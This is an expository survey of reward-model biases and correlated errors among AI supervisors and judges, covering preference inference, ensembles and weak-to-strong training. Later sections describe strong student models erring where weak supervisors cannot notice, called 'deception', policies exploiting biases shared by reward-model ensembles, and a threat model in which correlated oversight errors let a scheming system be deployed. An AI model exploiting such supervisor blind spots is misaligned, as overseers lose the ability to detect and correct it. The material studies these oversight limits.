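The features captured a good part of what drives people's choices. Using about four features per pair, the method predicted choices with an average ROC AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. Some raters in Community Alignment had written down their reasons, and 60% of these matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for random features.

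Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers because their embeddings were unlikely to reflect correctness. Their method can reveal that raters dislike refusals or enjoy jokes, but it isn't designed to find the kinds of false claims that raters miss.

### Inverse Constitutional AI

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, describe human choices with a language model alone. The name refers to Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model on feedback based on written principles. Findeis and colleagues work backwards from the feedback to a short list of principles that could explain it:

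1. Show a language model a pair of responses and the one that people chose, and ask for principles that explain the choice.
2. Cluster similar principles and take one from each cluster.
3. Ask a language model to apply each principle to every pair, choosing one response or saying that the principle is irrelevant.
4. Keep the principles that agree with people's choices most often, and discard those that apply to too few pairs.

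To look for biases, Findeis and colleagues generated 400 principles from 1,000 choices, picked out by hand those that suggested a bias, and tested them on about 13,000 choices from three datasets. The principle "provides a numbered list format" agreed with people's choices 62% to 73% of the time when it applied. Raters on LMArena (then called Chatbot Arena) tended to reject responses that put neutrality before information, while raters in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about contested topics, tended to choose them.

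The wording of a principle can make a preference sound worse than it is. The principle "Is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57% of the choices on Chatbot Arena, but the language model marked it as relevant to 97% of the pairs. It's unlikely that nearly every pair contained a response that was too long, so the model had probably just picked the longer one. In that case, the result shows a mild preference for longer responses, many of which may have deserved to win.

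Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets. Of the 50 leading features from their method, 43 significantly predicted people's choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. The principles tended to be broader, and none captured the preference for unsafe responses on LMArena.

### When a preference is an error

A description of people's choices may be wrong about which feature they were responding to. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. The student probably wanted small classes and a liberal arts education, but a preference for names early in the alphabet would explain the choice equally well. Findeis and colleagues warn that several lists of principles may explain the same data, and that agreement with the data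 doesn't prove that people used any of them.

The obvious interpretation of a preference can be misleading, as the sustainability result shows. Raters in Community Alignment strongly avoided responses that emphasised the environment, yet 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that the raters were avoiding content irrelevant to the question. If so, the raters were right, but a reward model trained on their choices could still wrongly mark down environmental advice for people who had asked for it.

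Rewriting experiments are better at identifying the feature responsible because they change it deliberately. Human raters can also help by correcting the explanation. In two experiments with about 450 people each, Wojtowicz and colleagues showed participants what a model had inferred from their choices about moral dilemmas or films and let them edit it. The edits improved predictions of participants' later choices. But a rater who confirms "I prefer confident answers" hasn't shown that the confident answers were correct.

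Some preferences are matters of taste rather than errors. Most raters in Community Alignment preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs, and neither group is wrong. The case that the LMArena raters erred is much stronger, but it depends on a standard from outside the data, that a chatbot should refuse toxic requests. Someone who rejected that standard could accept the same statistics and deny that they show an error.

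Each of these methods therefore gets its standard of correctness from elsewhere. Wang and colleagues relied on Claude and their own reading, Lai and colleagues on answer keys, and Findeis and colleagues on a manual selection. An answer key is the most reliable of these where one exists. A stronger judge can cover far more kinds of questions, but it won't reveal a bias it shares with the reward model.

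### From a name to an error rate and a repair

These methods name biases better than most of those described earlier, because every candidate is a description from the start. The name is usually easy to turn into a rule for finding cases. A few lines of code can detect triple spaces, and a language model can look for quotations without a citation. Detecting invented details is harder, because it requires checking the facts.

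But a named bias isn't necessarily a blind spot, because the preference may be too weak to change many verdicts. Suppose a correct answer scores 2 points more than a wrong one. The wrong answer would still lose if it gained 0.41 points from triple spaces, but it would win if it gained 2.52 from invented details. R(A) is an average change in score, so it doesn't measure how often the ranking becomes wrong. Like the description of a slice, a named bias still needs testing against trusted labels on ordinary cases.

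Naming a bias also makes it easier to correct, since one description can identify many bad labels at once and developers can create or relabel training examples to target the bias. Movva and colleagues reversed people's choices on the 1,000 LMArena pairs with the highest values for the refusal feature, then trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where random guessing would score 25%, and its performance on other tests did not get worse.

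Targeted training had a smaller effect in *RewardExplainer*. The researchers added the six biases to rejected responses and trained three reward models to keep ranking those responses lower. Average scores on a benchmark of known ways to fool reward models rose by 7.6, 8.5 and 1.0 points. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data gave much of the same gain, so the advantage of the targeted data was only 3.1, 2.5 and 0.4 points.

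Other researchers repair a reward model by editing its internal calculations. *BiasReducer* (2026) changes only the last layer, which turns the model's representation of a response into a score. It uses an encoder modelled on sparse autoencoders to find which attributes affect the score, then reduces the influence of those that matter for a given dataset. Averaged across five reward models, the gains on three benchmarks were 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, examined five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length, flattery and overconfidence persisted despite earlier work on all three. They also found new biases related to the styles of particular models and the order of answers. Their own edit reduced the simpler biases using few labelled examples, but they classify other failures as resistant to this kind of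 edit.

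## When the second opinion makes the same mistakes

Wang and colleagues' search for reward-model biases relied on a stronger judge, so it could not find a bias that the judge shared with the reward model. Any search for disagreement between two supervisors has this limit, which matters more when they often make the same errors.

### How shared errors hide a region

Suppose two supervisors grade the answers with invented sources, and each is wrong on 60% of them. If their errors are independent, the first is wrong and the second right on 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of these answers, and the reverse happens on another 24%. They disagree on 48%, far more than on ordinary answers, so these answers stand out. If both are wrong about exactly the same answers, they never disagree on this group, and comparing their grades doesn't reveal the errors.

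Most pairs of supervisors fall between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that covers them all. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, then

share of cases on which both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

For two supervisors with error rates of 60%, this gives:

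| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Disagree | Share of the first supervisor's errors that disagreement exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 48% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 42% | 36% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 24% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 54% | 12% | 10% |
| 1 | 60% | 0% | 0% |

When the two supervisors are equally accurate, the last column is simply their accuracy multiplied by (1 − ρ).

A low correlation across all cases does not rule out a shared blind spot. Suppose the two supervisors make identical errors on the 200 answers with invented sources, but err independently on the other 9,800, at the usual rate of 3.9%. The correlation between their errors across all 10,000 answers would be only about 0.23.

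### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two language models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both got it wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

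More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for models having the same developer or design. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models with a different measure:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their errors were independent. Two models that are each 70% accurate on four-option questions would both be right 49% of the time and choose the same wrong answer 3% of the time, so their expected agreement is 52%. If they actually agree on 76% of the questions, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities models give each answer.

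Similarity also affected grading when Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). The link between similarity and marks remained for all nine judges after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

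These models are now old, but recent ones show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked AI judges which of two responses was better and compared their choices with reference labels. The table gives results for 400 pairs of responses. The "frontier" judges are GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and three Gemini models, and the open judges are much smaller models.

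| Judges | Average accuracy | Average error correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 open | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| 6 frontier | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| 6 frontier and 5 open | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

A group of n judges whose errors have a correlation of ρ is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Adding more judges cannot raise this number above 1/ρ, which is about 1.8 for a correlation of 0.56. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of different small models on rough numerical estimates correlated at 0.59, so by the same formula 30 estimates were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones.

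More capable judges therefore share a larger fraction of their errors, but they make fewer shared errors in total. Applied to the averages in the table, the formula from the start of this section implies that two open judges would both be wrong on about 16% of the pairs, and two frontier judges (GPT, Claude or Grok) on about 5%. But a second open judge would expose about 53% of the first one's errors by disagreeing, while a second frontier judge would expose only about 40%.

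Mistakes in the reference labels may explain some of this correlation. If judges are right 95% of the time and err independently, but 3% of the labels are wrong, the measured correlation between their errors would be about 0.33, because two judges who correctly reject a wrong label appear to share an error. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed their results, but they report this for the less accurate open judges, whose errors far outnumber those in the labels.

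In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 leading models all failed on the same 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3%. A standard statistical model, using the average correlation between pairs of models, predicted that all 15 would fail on only 0.1%. The shared errors seem to be concentrated in a few questions, which could mean that the models have a blind spot in common or that the answer key is wrong on those questions.

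Forecasts avoid this problem because later events supply the correct answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some of this correlation comes from events that nobody could have foreseen, but so does some of the correlation among human forecasters.

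### Averaging several reward models

Developers can combine several reward models into an *ensemble*, for example by averaging their scores, hoping each will correct the others' errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this by training five language models from scratch at each of three sizes. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting values and in which samples of a large text collection they were trained on. The researchers then turned each model into a reward model five times, with a different random seed each time.

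The 25 reward models of a given size had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. They disagreed more after a language model had trained on the scores of one of them, especially if the reward models came from different original models. Ensembles therefore helped. In one test, each reward model or ensemble picked the best of many summaries, and a larger reward model compared that summary with an ordinary one. The picked summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble built from one original model, and 90% with an ensemble built from five.

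But Eisenstein and colleagues also found five faults that ensembles did not prevent, because every member of the ensemble rewarded them. In the human preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After training on the ensemble's scores, about half of the assistant's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers.

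Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, explain this mathematically. Each reward model's score can be written as

score = true quality + shared error + individual error

Averaging more reward models shrinks their individual errors but not the error they share. Training on the average of n reward models provably approaches the result of training on true quality plus the shared error, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If every reward model in an ensemble gave invented details the extra 2.52 points that Wang and colleagues measured, the average would too, however many models it included.

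### What a stronger student copies

A supervisor's own student can also provide a second opinion. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a small model learned a task from correct labels and then labelled new cases, and a much larger model trained on those labels. The same large model trained on correct labels served as a ceiling. The main measure was the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

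If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between itself and a GPT-2-level supervisor. When predicting which chatbot response people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%, which is discouraging if we hope a reward model will learn to avoid its supervisor's errors.

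The researchers also measured how often the student agreed with the supervisor, both overall and on cases that the supervisor had got wrong. An invented example for a task with two possible answers shows what these figures reveal:

| | Student right | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | 64% | 6% |
| Supervisor wrong | 16% | 14% |

The supervisor is 70% accurate and the student 80%. The student has copied nearly half of the supervisor's errors and added some of its own. The two disagree on 22% of cases, and the student is right on 73% of those, so an expert looking for the supervisor's errors would do well to start there. But disagreement doesn't reveal the 14% of cases where the student copied the supervisor's error. The agreement rate gives a lower bound on this share. The two agree on 78% of cases, and the supervisor is right on only 70%, so both must be wrong on at least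 8%.

In the real experiments, the student's agreement with the supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students did. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor's label, reduced copying further. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this term raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

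When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors. An expert could therefore look for those errors among the cases where the student disagreed with the supervisor early in training but agreed by the end.

Goel and colleagues found that students gained more from training when they initially differed more from their supervisor. In 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks, the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, though it weakened to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy. A student similar to its supervisor has less to learn from it and is also less useful for finding the supervisor's mistakes.

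### Confident errors where the teacher is unsure

A student can also make errors that its supervisor is poorly equipped to notice. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) used a weaker model's labels to train stronger students to be harmless, then added a conflicting goal, such as helpfulness. The students then got some cases wrong that they would otherwise have got right. In almost every experiment, some of these new errors fell on cases well within the student's knowledge but outside the weaker model's. The proportion of new errors that fell on such cases grew with the gap in ability between the two models. Yang and colleagues call this "deception", but they counted errors and did not measure intent. Training a model of intermediate size first and using it to supervise the strongest one helped only partly.

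Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, propose a simpler measure. Each model's confidence score is close to 1 if it strongly prefers the better of two responses and close to 0 if it strongly prefers the worse one. The measure is the share of the student's errors for which

student's score < 0.25, and 0.25 < teacher's score < 0.75

In other words, the student was confidently wrong and the teacher was unsure. The researchers trained each model either by imitating preferred responses or by reinforcement learning, and tested the students on two collections of human preferences:

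| Teacher's training | Student's training | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Imitation | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Imitation | Reinforcement learning | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | Imitation | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 45.7% | 7.3% |

The measure was highest when the student's confidence varied most, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the eight results. Osooli and colleagues suggest that this variance could serve as an early warning. But some of the correlation follows from the definition, because a student whose scores all stay near 0.5 cannot be confidently wrong. The sample is also small, and all eight results come from Llama models. The variance does not explain why the worst combination differed between the two datasets, which suggests that the teacher's training also matters.

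The measure is designed to exclude mistakes that both models make with confidence. If a supervisor confidently approves invented sources and its student has learned to do the same, those answers would score zero. The measure finds errors that the supervisor could in principle have flagged for help, but when the student shares its blind spot, the supervisor has no signal to flag them.

### Undetected errors in automated alignment research

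AI companies hope to use AI agents to research how to make more advanced AI systems safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could go badly wrong even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the work. The research must support an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the chance that the next system is not *scheming*, that is, covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

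1. Nobody can safely let a dangerous system loose to see what it does, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence such as honesty tests.
2. Judging what this evidence shows, and combining many pieces of it, are tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.
3. Agents trained on human judgement will therefore make systematic errors that human reviewers miss.
4. These errors will probably be harder to find than those in human research. Agents make unfamiliar kinds of mistake, produce more work than people can review carefully, and may use arguments that people cannot follow. Copies of a model also share their weights and training data, so their errors coincide more often.
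5. The result could be a convincing assessment that leads a company to deploy a dangerous system.

The assessment can fail even if every study is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a system is not scheming, but all rely on the same assumption. Suppose the system is initially as likely to be scheming as not, and each paper reports a test that a non-scheming system always passes and a scheming one passes half the time. If the tests are independent, passing all ten lowers the chance that the system is scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is wrong, in which case a scheming system would also pass every test. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, and a hundred such papers would barely lower it.

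The argument shows how such a failure could happen, but not how likely it is. Measurements of shared errors support its claim about correlation, although most come from questions with known answers rather than from research.

### Making the supervisors less alike

To reduce shared mistakes, developers can choose supervisors whose errors differ, train them on independent data, and have experts check cases on which all the supervisors agree.

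Choosing different kinds of supervisor helps expose more errors, but an expert would have to check many more cases to find them. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of frontier and open judges had an average correlation of only 0.07. On the figures above, a typical open judge would expose about 55% of the errors of a judge like GPT, Claude or Grok, compared with 40% for another of those three. But it would disagree with the frontier judge on about 35% of cases instead of 6%, and only about one disagreement in eight would be the frontier judge's mistake.

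Using models from different developers is not enough to prevent shared mistakes. The judges in the comparison of GPT, Claude and Grok all came from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers called *probes* to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly.

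Independent training data plausibly helps, but this is less well tested. Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles improved when their members were trained on different samples of text, but all the samples came from one collection. Models from different companies probably also learn from much of the same public text. As in the house-extension example, giving one supervisor extra information may help more than adding another model trained in a similar way.

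### Checking cases on which everyone agrees

The two supervisors in the earlier example make identical errors on answers with invented sources and independent errors elsewhere. They disagree on about 730 of the 10,000 answers, and none of those 730 has an invented source. An expert who spent all 500 checks on disagreements would find hundreds of errors but learn nothing about the blind spot.

If the expert instead used 250 of those checks on a random sample of the other 9,270 or so answers, they would expect to find only three or four errors. But about nine in ten of the supervisors' shared errors involve invented sources, so nearly every error found would point to the blind spot. The chance of finding no errors involving invented sources is about 4%. Errors are rare among the answers the supervisors agree on, but they are far more informative about a shared blind spot than errors among disagreements.

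Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without trusted labels. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72, they share an error, and we can tell this without knowing which claim is false. Gorbett and colleagues found that up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and that contradictions alone proved at least 11% false. Like other consistency checks, this one misses errors that the models make consistently.

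The researchers also trained a detector that uses the models' internal activity to pick out shared errors among accepted claims. Its ROC AUC was 0.82 on familiar kinds of claim but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets. The detector might help an expert decide which agreed cases to check first, but the expert still needs a random sample to look for kinds of error that the detector has never seen.

All of this requires someone who can supply the trusted labels. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that anyone can do so for the hardest judgements about AI safety. They suggest testing supervision methods on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts cannot, or on research completed too recently for the AI agents to have learned the results. Researchers would know the right answer in both cases, so they could count the errors that a whole panel of supervisors missed.
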